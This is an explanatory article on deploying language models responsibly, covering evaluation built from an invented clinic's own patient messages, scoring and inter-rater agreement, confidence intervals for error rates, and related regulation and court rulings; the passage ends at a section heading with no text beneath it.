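# Responsible deployment of language models: testing, human review, monitoring, model replacement and documentation

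## What deploying a language model involves and where the practices come from

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given passage and uses this to write a reply one small piece at a time. Deploying a model means putting it to regular use in a product or workplace, where people act on what it writes. Responsible deployment means checking whether that use is safe and useful, keeping it that way, and being able to demonstrate this afterwards.

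Most organisations that use a language model pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access instead of training their own. Their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. The company that trains a model or serves it to others is the provider, and the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work is the deployer.

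### The parts of a deployed system

In an invented example, a clinic service receives 2,000 messages a week from patients. Of these, 600 are clinical, such as a question about a rash that appeared after a new tablet, and 1,400 are administrative, such as a request to move an appointment. A hosted model, which runs on the model provider's machines, drafts a reply to each message.

A deployed system consists of everything that shapes the output: the model, prompt, retrieved documents, tools, filters and settings. Suppose a patient asks her clinic whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The clinic's software retrieves her list of medicines and the clinic's leaflet on painkillers. It combines these with her question and the clinic's standing instructions (plain language, no changes of dose) into a prompt, which it sends to the model's provider. The model may call a tool,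 which is a separate program, to do something such as read the appointment book. It then returns a draft reply, subject to settings such as a length limit. A filter checks the draft for content that the clinic never wants to send, and drafts that pass go to a staff inbox.

A fault in any of these parts can look like a fault in the model. If the leaflet is two years out of date, the model may summarise it perfectly and the patient will still get bad advice. The clinic therefore can't learn much about its own drafts from a published score for the model alone. A member of staff who rewrites the prompt also changes the system, even if the provider changes nothing. To work out later which part went wrong, the clinic needs a trace, the stored record of one request: the input, the versions in use, the intermediate steps, the output and what staff did with it.

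### Why the same input can give different outputs

Send the same message twice and the two drafts will often differ. The main cause is deliberate. A model works in tokens, chunks of text about the length of a short word. For every token *i* that could come next it computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *T* is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If the model gives "food" 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5% after "take the tablets with" at a temperature of 1, the same scores give about 88%, 11% and 0.5% at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%.

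Small chances of choosing a less likely token add up over a whole reply. If a model had a 98% chance of choosing the most likely token at each step, it would do so throughout a 150-token reply in only about 5% of runs (0.98^150). Most of the other replies would mean the same thing, but some would not, particularly if they differed in a word like "yes" or "no" near the start.

A temperature of zero reduces the variation but does not always eliminate it. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and the two replies diverge from that token on. Some hosted models do not let the caller set the temperature.

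Other causes lie outside the model. The patient's record may have changed since yesterday, or the provider may have moved the clinic to a newer model. Providers usually offer a model under both a snapshot, which is a dated identifier for one fixed version, and an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. A deployer that calls an alias can therefore get different behaviour without having changed anything itself.

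One good answer in a demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a system is. A useful test measures how often the system gets a given kind of case right, which requires many cases.

### Who answers for the output

The provider chooses the training data, trains the model and decides how long each version stays available. The deployer chooses the task, writes the prompt, supplies the documents and decides whether someone checks an output before it takes effect. Each also lacks information the other has. When a clinic deploys a model, for example, the provider has never seen the clinic's patients, and the clinic cannot inspect the training data.

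Documentation is meant to close part of this gap. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, asks providers in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) to tell downstream developers which uses are appropriate, what the model's limits are and how to reduce the risks. Deployment can also involve more than a provider and a developer, and the coalition later extended its guidance to companies that adapt models, companies that host them and developers who build applications with them.

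Someone who gets a wrong answer from a language model usually sees only the deployer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, arose from a wrong answer given by an airline's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights on that basis. The airline refused the refund because its policy, which was set out on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, excluded claims made after travel.

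Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website". It also rejected the argument that a correct page elsewhere on the site excused the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

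The Air Canada ruling, like other small-claims rulings of this kind, does not bind other courts. Air Canada never disclosed what sort of software the chatbot was, so the case may not have involved a language model. No supplier was a party, so the ruling does not settle how a deployer and a provider would share a loss. But the standard the tribunal applied, reasonable care to ensure that information is accurate, is easy to apply to other deployers and does not require perfection. A company that had tested its chatbot on questions about refunds and kept the results would at least have had evidence of care.

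### The five practices and how they connect

Domain evaluation means testing the system on cases drawn from the work it will do and scoring it by that field's standards. Human review means a person checks an output before it takes effect and can change or stop it. Monitoring means continuing to measure how the system behaves in live use. Planning for replacement covers what a deployer does before and during a change of model, including one the provider imposes. Documentation means recording the results in a model card, a short structured document on what a model or system is for, how it was tested and where it fails.

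The deployer tests the model first because the results determine how much review its outputs need. Before the test, the deployer defines a serious error as an output that would cause harm or substantial cost if someone acted on it. For the invented clinic, a draft telling a patient to continue a medicine that she should stop would surely count. Clinicians can score the drafts, or the clinic can use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's outputs. If the test found a serious error in 1 clinical draft out of 100, about six of the 600 clinical drafts each week would contain one, and the clinic would have good reason to have a person review every clinical draft. If serious errors were much rarer in administrative drafts and had milder consequences, lighter checks might be justified.

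Monitoring then checks both of those decisions against what happens in live use. Live messages may differ from the test cases, and the mix of messages can change. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the system's behaviour or its results. Reviewers also miss errors, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. An error that passes review and takes effect is an escaped error. The clinic can estimate how many there are by carefully checking an audit sample, a set of outputs drawn at random from live use.

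When deployers replace a model, they have to revisit testing, human review and monitoring, because the error rate was measured on the old model, and the level of review and the monitoring baselines were based on that rate. Even a model that is better on average can introduce regressions, which are cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Deployers do not always choose when to switch, since providers eventually retire every hosted model and stop serving it. The card that documents the system must also be updated to describe the new model.

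### Where the practices come from

Many of these practices are older than language models. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, guidance for banks on the risk of relying on statistical models, such as those used to estimate loan losses. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. Under its principles, a bank generally validates a model before first use, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, monitors it for deterioration and records its limitations. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change.

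The passage on vendors closely matches the clinic's situation. A bank that buys a model may never receive the code or the data behind it, but the supervisors think the bank should still validate and monitor the product. However, a footnote excludes generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (models that act on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, one of the three supervisors, repeats the exclusion in its bulletin. A bank has to rely on its general risk management for these tools. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the agencies planned to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI.

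The exclusion also reflects a practical difficulty. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A bank can check a forecast of loan losses against actual losses, but it has no single later figure to check a drafted letter against, so someone has to judge the letter's quality.

In June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, three companies that sold language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, issued a joint statement in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). Its first part, on misuse, calls for usage rules that forbid material harm such as spam and fraud, enforced through rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for anomalous activity. The second, on unintentional harm, recommends comprehensive evaluation, less biased training data and documentation of known weaknesses, with safety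 advice for particular uses. Under the third, companies should build diverse teams, publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who label data and review outputs with respect.

The statement covers evaluation, documentation of weaknesses, and monitoring, although the monitoring is meant to catch people who misuse the model. It does not discuss how a deployer should plan to replace its model, or having a person review individual high-stakes decisions. On human review, it comes closest when it recommends that usage rules name domains needing extra scrutiny. These gaps make sense, since the three companies that wrote the statement based its principles on their experience of serving models over an API. They expected the recommendations to change a good deal. Percy Liang of Stanford University welcomed the statement, but said that it took the perspective of model developers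 and that more voices were needed.

Later documents fill some of the gaps. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that draws on its supervisory work and its trials with firms. The collection covers consumer protection, governance and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Operational resilience bears on model replacement, and O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reported the FCA's concern about dependence on suppliers.

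| Document | Written for | Which of the five practices | Limits for a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | All five, in general terms | Voluntary; sets no error rates or review thresholds |
| Partnership on AI (2023) | Providers of frontier models, in the checklist for hosted access | Testing, monitoring, documentation, retirement | Treats retirement as the provider's decision |
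| FCA (2026) | UK financial firms | Examples by regulatory theme; resilience bears on replacement | Explains how existing rules apply |
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 (2026) | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets | Testing, monitoring, documentation | Excludes generative and agentic AI; sets no enforceable standards |

Binding law is taking effect more slowly. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan as examples. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education,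 and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The Act also uses "provider" more broadly than everyday speech. An organisation that builds a system around another company's model and puts it into service under its own name can legally be the system's provider, with a provider's heavier duties. A deployer in Europe that has written its own prompts and connected its own documents should work out which role it has well before those dates.

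## Building an evaluation from the deployment's own cases

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers, which researchers use to compare models. Providers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and a deployer usually sees these before any other evidence. The scores help a deployer draw up a shortlist, but they are weak evidence about the invented clinic's drafts, because its patients did not write the questions and the model answered them without the clinic's prompt, leaflets or staff.

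### How far results can fall below a good score

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this gap in a randomised experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

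Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

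The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model. But they suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and only 34% of these were correct. The conditions that people finally wrote down were correct only slightly more often (38.7%). Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

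Bean and colleagues also checked whether a cheaper test would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while people using it scored below 20%. They then replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

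The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers expected later models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better. A deployer should therefore not apply the 2024 percentages to a current model. Another limitation is that the participants were reading about an illness instead of having one. The design is still worth copying, particularly the control group, which made it possible to see that people did at least as well with a search engine.

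A benchmark score can also understate what a model can do. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that some base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) did badly on a test of clinical decisions partly because they were unfamiliar with its format. Their scores rose substantially after the researchers briefly trained them on the test's own questions, using a single labelled example.

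### What a better test can fix

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 experiment to find where performance dropped. They started from the benchmark result and made the conditions more realistic one step at a time.

| Conditions | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full scenario written by doctors, one prompt | 95% | |
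| Patient's own words, one prompt | 83% | 12 points |
| Patient's own words, back-and-forth conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Final answer given by the real user | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops come from task assumptions, the researchers' term for assumptions about whether the test's prompts and conversations resemble the real ones. A deployer can check these by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the test, and better test cases can remove the problem. If *P*_B is the distribution of prompts and replies in the benchmark and *P*_D the distribution in deployment, a task assumption is one that a test of the hypothesis *P*_B = *P*_D could show to be false.

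The last drop comes from outcome assumptions, which concern whether a good score leads to a good result. The benchmark counted the model's answer as the final decision, but in the experiment a person made the decision and often chose something else. No collection of prompts and replies can show what people will do with a reply, so a deployer has to study their behaviour. Raman and colleagues describe another example, a trial in which health workers used a language model when ordering tests for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with the model's help, but they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. Similarly, if the invented clinic's staff liked the drafts, that would not prove that patients were getting better replies.

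The researchers write the whole gap as a sum, with one term for each assumption *a*:

*R*_D − *R*_B = Σₐ Γₐ

*R*_D is performance in deployment, *R*_B is performance on the benchmark and Γₐ is the part of the difference that the researchers attribute to assumption *a*. They caution that the split is approximate and depends on the order of the steps. If they had introduced conversation first and the patients' own words second, the 12 and 19 points might have been different, although their sum would still be 31. The 30 points for outcome assumptions are the remainder, so they include anything the first two steps failed to capture. All the numbers come from one experiment, and the researchers do not expect them to hold elsewhere. They suggest using the method to decide which assumptions to test first.

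BenchmarkCards are a proposed type of short document in which the designers of a benchmark state its assumptions. A card records the benchmark's intended use, who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the test involves one prompt or a conversation, whether it treats the model's output as the final decision, and what outcome it measures. The deployer then marks which of these assumptions hold in its own setting. Nobody has yet validated the cards, but the questions are useful without a formal card.

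Suppose the invented clinic is considering a medical exam benchmark. Patients write their own messages and leave things out, so the benchmark's complete, expert-written questions are a poor match. The clinic usually answers a single message, so using one prompt per case matters less than it did in the 2024 experiment. Staff edit each clinical draft, so the model's output is not the final decision. The clinic therefore needs a test built from real patient messages, and later a study of what staff do with the drafts.

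### Defining the task and ranking the failures

A domain evaluation begins with a written definition of the task, covering who writes the input, what the system may use, who reads the output and what they do next. The clinic's definition might be "draft a reply to a patient's message, using the patient's record and our leaflets, for a member of staff to edit and send". The definition should also list what the system must not attempt, such as changing a dose.

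Next, the people who currently do the work list the ways a draft could go wrong. At the clinic, these are doctors, nurses, receptionists and whoever handles complaints. They need to turn broad aims into things a scorer can check. For a chatbot that answers from a set of documents, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) breaks "accurate" down into checks such as whether dates and numbers match the source and whether the system declines to answer when its sources are insufficient. The list should also include unnecessary refusals, since a draft that tells every patient to telephone the surgery would be safe but useless.

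The group ranks the failures by the harm they would cause. For the clinic, the worst might be missing an emergency, followed by giving wrong advice about a medicine and disclosing another patient's details. All three would count as serious errors. A wrong appointment time would rank lower, and an awkward tone lower still.

A single error rate hides these differences. Innovating for the Public Good, a US non-profit organisation, commissioned a test of how seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, answered questions about the November 2026 midterm elections. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.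 An election office deciding whether to offer such a service would need both figures, but the second matters more.

### Choosing the cases

Most of the cases should be a random sample of real past inputs, with names and other identifying details removed. The clinic might leave the spelling mistakes in and draw from a full year of messages, so that the sample includes both hay fever and winter coughs. If staff picked the messages themselves, they would tend to choose memorable or tidy ones.

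A deployer with no past messages has to find the closest substitute. The election testers took their questions word for word from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions, so the wording came from real people, although people may type differently into a chatbot than into a search box. They also asked four of the questions in Spanish in three states. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, a difference that an English-only test would have missed. A deployer should check that its sample includes enough cases from each group of users whose results might differ, and draw extra cases from the small groups if it does not.

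Random sampling will miss many of the dangerous cases because they are rare. If one clinical message in 500 describes an emergency, a random sample of 150 has about a 74% chance of containing none at all (0.998^150). The clinic has to add such cases on purpose, from incident reports, complaints and its clinicians' experience. It also needs cases in which the information given to the model is missing or wrong, since the model is only one part of the system. The invented clinic settles on this mix of 300:

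| Part of the invented test | Cases | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clinical | 150 | Random sample of the past year's clinical messages | A rash after starting a new tablet |
| Ordinary administrative | 50 | Random sample of the past year's administrative messages | A request to move an appointment |
| Rare and dangerous | 70 | Past incidents, complaints and cases written by clinicians | Chest pain mentioned in the last line of a prescription request |
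| Faulty information | 30 | Real messages paired with an altered record or leaflet | A leaflet that contradicts the patient's record |

Only 30% of the clinic's live messages are clinical, but they make up half of this test before the dangerous cases are added, because most of the harm could occur there. The clinic must therefore report the results for each part separately. Suppose it found serious errors in 3 of the 150 ordinary clinical drafts (2%) and 7 of the 70 dangerous ones (10%). Pooling them would give 10 in 220, or 4.5%, which is not the error rate for either kind of message. The clinic can estimate its live rate only from the random samples, and it must later calculate how uncertain that estimate is.

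The clinic should keep the 300 cases away from whoever writes the prompt. Someone who rewrites a prompt until it passes a set of cases may only have fitted it to those cases, and its score will then be too high. Arabov's university textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) gives the standard advice to separate the final test data and avoid repeatedly tuning on it. The clinic could set aside another 100 messages for working on the prompt. All of a patient's messages about the same problem should go into the same set, since otherwise the prompt writer would already have seen part of the test.

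### Writing the scoring guide and measuring agreement

A scoring guide states what an acceptable output must contain and what would make it a minor or a serious error. The clinic's clinicians write it before anyone sees the system's drafts, so that the drafts do not influence the standard. Two rules from the invented guide might look like this:

| Kind of message | Acceptable | Minor error | Serious error |
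|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about combining medicines, such as ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets | Advises waiting until a clinician or pharmacist has checked, and marks the message for one | Gives the right advice but the wrong opening hours for the pharmacy | States that the combination is safe without a check, or leaves the decision to the patient |
| Mentions a symptom on the clinic's emergency list | Puts the advice to seek emergency care first, in plain words | Puts that advice first but adds irrelevant material | Omits the advice, or puts it after a suggestion to wait or book an appointment |

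The second rule could push a prompt writer towards prompts that send everyone to hospital. The guide therefore needs a matching rule for false alarms, which the clinic should count separately. Bean and colleagues also recorded overestimates and underestimates of urgency as separate errors, because their consequences differ.

Two people with the right expertise then score every draft without seeing each other's scores. For the clinical cases these might be a doctor and a senior nurse, and for the administrative ones two experienced receptionists. Mixing in some unlabelled replies that staff wrote in the past gives the clinic a baseline, since its staff presumably make mistakes too.

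The percentage of drafts on which two scorers agree can be misleading when serious errors are rare. Suppose they score 200 drafts. Both mark the same 6 as serious errors, each marks 5 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 184. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, but two people who mostly said "pass" would agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

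κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.95, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each scorer marked 11 of the 200 drafts, or 5.5%, as serious, so *p*ₑ = 0.055² + 0.945² ≈ 0.896 and κ ≈ 0.52. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Of the 16 drafts that at least one scorer marked as serious, both marked only 6.

Kappa has no universal pass mark, and the clinic will usually learn more from reading the ten disputed drafts than from the number. If the doctor and the nurse disagree about whether "see how you feel tomorrow" is acceptable advice for a particular symptom, the guide needs a clearer rule. They can revise the guide, score the affected drafts again and ask a third clinician to settle any remaining disagreements. The clinic should keep the original scores, because the level of agreement before discussion shows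 how much of the final error rate depends on judgement.

Software can do some of the scoring if someone has checked its scores against human scores. In the 2024 experiment, a program compared the conditions participants wrote down with the doctors' lists, allowing for misspellings. The researchers set the program's tolerance using 200 answers they had scored by hand, and 95.8% of the answers it accepted were correct. A model grader needs the same kind of check before the clinic relies on it.

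### Running the test on the system as served

The clinic should test the whole system exactly as it will run when handling patients' messages, including the same model snapshot, and save a trace of every case.

Test results can also depend on which of a provider's products the tester uses. During the 2024 US election season, journalists at Proof News tested several models' answers to voters' questions through the providers' APIs. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies said the testers had not seen their election safeguards because the tests used the APIs. Representatives of Meta and Google expected their consumer chatbots to best reflect the companies' work on accuracy. Anthropic said that its safeguards would reach its Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

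If the companies were right, the test did not fairly represent their chatbots, but it would still have been informative for a business building on the API, such as the invented clinic. A clinic manager who tries patient messages in a provider's public chatbot is testing a system with different instructions, and possibly different safeguards, from the one the clinic will run.

Finished products also differed widely in the 2026 election test. Gardner reports that Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. These products have their own search tools and instructions, so the same companies' models may have different error rates inside someone else's system.

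The clinic should run some cases more than once, because the same input can produce different outputs. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex 5.2, since superseded, 20 times to write a program for the same statistical analysis. Three of the programs did not run, eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human experts in a 2016 competition with the same task, and five produced extreme errors. Two of those errors were more than 100 billion times the natural spread of the data.

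An occasional bad draft could do the most harm in the dangerous cases, so the clinic could run those 70 five times each and the other 230 once, for a total of 580 drafts. A dangerous case that fails in even one of its five runs counts as a failure, because each patient gets only one reply. But when the clinic estimates an error rate, it should not count five drafts of the same case as five separate cases.

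### Testing every change to the prompt

Prompts are easy to edit, but an edit that sounds like an obvious improvement can make the model worse at something else. Commey tested this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each. The tasks were extracting information from a text into a strict machine-readable format, answering questions from supplied passages with citations, and following instructions about things such as length and layout. Commey compared a basic prompt with four altered versions, including one that only added general-purpose rules.

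Those rules raised the number of extraction cases Qwen passed from 4 to 22 out of 30, but lowered the number of question-answering cases it passed from 26 to 9. With the same rules, the number of question-answering cases Llama passed rose slightly, from 19 to 22. A different prompt with fuller instructions raised Llama's extraction passes from 0 to 28 but lowered its question-answering passes from 19 to 16.

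Changes of three cases could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 26 to 9 is unlikely to be. The experiment has other limits. One person wrote the prompts, cases and checks, the models were small enough to run on a desktop computer, and each case ran only once per prompt. The question-answering checks looked for a citation and certain expected words, so a failed case was not necessarily a false answer. Larger models may be less sensitive to such changes. Still, the experiment shows that an edit can help one task and harm another, which is reason enough to test edits before using them.

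Suppose someone at the invented clinic adds "always be warm and reassuring" to the prompt after patients complain about cold replies. The tone improves, but some drafts now open with reassurance and don't mention emergency care until the third paragraph, which the scoring guide counts as a serious error. Checking a few ordinary messages would probably not reveal this. The clinic can try each edit on its 100 practice messages, which should include some dangerous ones, and run the full test before the new prompt goes live. If it runs the full test often, it will gradually fit the prompt to those cases too, so it should replace some of them with new ones from time to time. The clinic will need the cases again when it changes models.

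### Moving from the test to real use

A system that passes the test is ready for a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which it drafts replies to live messages while staff answer as usual without seeing the drafts. Over two weeks the invented clinic would collect 4,000 drafts, about 1,200 of them clinical. It could score a random 200 of these against the same guide and compare them with what staff sent. A silent trial exposes problems that testing on past messages cannot, such as records that load too slowly or a new kind of question. The drafts can't harm anyone through bad advice, but patients' messages go to the provider, so the clinic needs its privacy and data agreements in place first.

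A silent trial tests the task assumptions on live messages, but it cannot test the outcome assumptions because nobody acts on the drafts. To test those, the clinic needs a period of limited use, perhaps with five staff at one site who review every draft before sending it. The software could show drafts for a random half of the messages and leave staff to answer the other half unaided. Clinicians would then score the sent replies without knowing which began as drafts. Like the 2024 experiment, this compares people using the model with people working without it.

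A small trial will catch common problems more reliably than rare ones. If 1% of replies contained a serious error, the 200 replies in each half would contain about two such errors, and a real difference between replies written with and without the drafts could easily go unnoticed. The clinic should also decide in advance what would make it stop the trial, such as a single reply that missed an emergency and reached a patient.

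Raman and colleagues recommend a similar progression, which they compare to the phases of a drug trial. The deployer first tests the task assumptions and improves the system where performance drops. It then ranks the outcome assumptions using expert knowledge and published research, and runs behavioural studies or randomised trials only for the most important ones that lack evidence. Bean and colleagues likewise suggest testing a system in more realistic conditions only after it succeeds on written scenarios.

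### Whether the effort is worth it

Scoring takes most of the time in building an evaluation. If each of the invented clinic's 580 drafts takes three minutes to score and two people score every one, scoring takes 58 hours of staff time. Writing the guide, removing personal details and settling disagreements would add to that. Many organisations will object that this is too much work. A small clinic would notice the hours, but they are modest for a system that will draft more than 100,000 replies a year.

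Raman and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a few samples from the real setting are enough to test task assumptions, and that most of the cost comes at the start. They give no figures for the cost of such a test, and their argument is weaker for outcome assumptions, where the cost of studying behaviour varies and can be high. The 2024 experiment paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, not counting the time of seven doctors and the research team. A trial with real patients would cost far more.

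The effort can also vary with the stakes. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a set that a team runs after every change, at least 100 for a system at an early stage, and more where the risks are higher. These figures are rules of thumb, not experimental findings. A company that uses a model to summarise its own meetings might reasonably start at the low end with one scorer, but a clinic should not.

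Such a test is narrow by design. A good result at one clinic does not show that the same system would work at another, whose patients might be older or write in other languages. The second clinic could borrow the scoring guide and the dangerous cases, but it would need its own random sample. A more serious weakness is that the test is built from past cases and the failures the experts thought of, so it could not include a medicine that reached the market last month or a kind of mistake that nobody at the clinic had imagined. Whenever the silent trial or live use reveals one of these, the clinic should add it to the test.

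## Estimating the error rate and deciding whether to release

Suppose the invented clinic draws 300 clinical drafts at random from its silent trial, and its clinicians find serious errors in 6 of them. The observed rate is 2.0%, but in another 300 drafts from the same system they might easily find serious errors in 3, or in 10. Before deciding whether to release the system, the clinic needs to know which true error rates are compatible with this result.

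### The interval around an error rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion such as an error rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ] ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 errors in 300 cases, the numerator is 0.0264 ± 0.0171 and the denominator is 1.0128, so the interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. At 600 clinical drafts a week, that means about 6 to 26 serious errors before human review.

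Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, *p̂* ± 1.96 √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*], which gives 0.4% to 3.6% here. Its approximation works for thousands of cases but tends to make the interval too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 cases, the simpler formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests of up to a few hundred cases.

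The simple formula fails when a test finds no errors, because the interval then has no width. The rule of three is a quick substitute. If *n* cases contain no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A system with error rate *p* passes *n* cases without an error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 cases is therefore consistent with a rate of about 1%, or six serious errors a week at the clinic. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

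Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases. If the clinicians scored all 1,200 clinical drafts from the silent trial and again found an error rate of 2.0%, the interval would narrow to about 1.3% to 3.0%. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so scoring more cases would not protect the clinic against a faulty scoring guide or a change in what patients ask.

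### Splitting results by case type

Separate results for the four parts of the clinic's 300-case test might look like this:

| Part of the invented test | Serious errors | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clinical | 3 of 150 | 2.0% | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| Ordinary administrative | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Rare and dangerous | 7 of 70 | 10.0% | 4.9% to 19.2% |
| Faulty information | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 1.8% to 21.3% |

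Each interval is much wider than it would be with 300 cases. The administrative sample contained no errors, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of one in 14 drafts.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) show both the benefit and the drawback of splitting results by subject. They reworded 100 exam questions to refer to their topics indirectly, and gave both versions to six models that have since been superseded. Average accuracy fell by 7.0 points overall, but by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Each subject had only about 17 questions, and the drops listed by subject average 11.5 points, which does not match the overall 7.0, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

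A test result can describe a model's performance on the particular questions in the test or across the wider population of similar questions. NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistical models for AI evaluation introduced in NIST's *New Report* in February 2026, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly on a fixed test without differing clearly in general.

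The clinic wants to know about next month's messages, so it needs the generalized figure for its ordinary cases. Staff chose the 70 dangerous cases deliberately, so the 10% describes only those cases. The interval around it applies to other dangerous messages only if the clinic is willing to treat the 70 as typical.

NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. It often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging when NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It needs more assumptions, and a deployer with one system and 300 cases can reasonably use Wilson intervals instead.

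### Why repeated runs do not replace more cases

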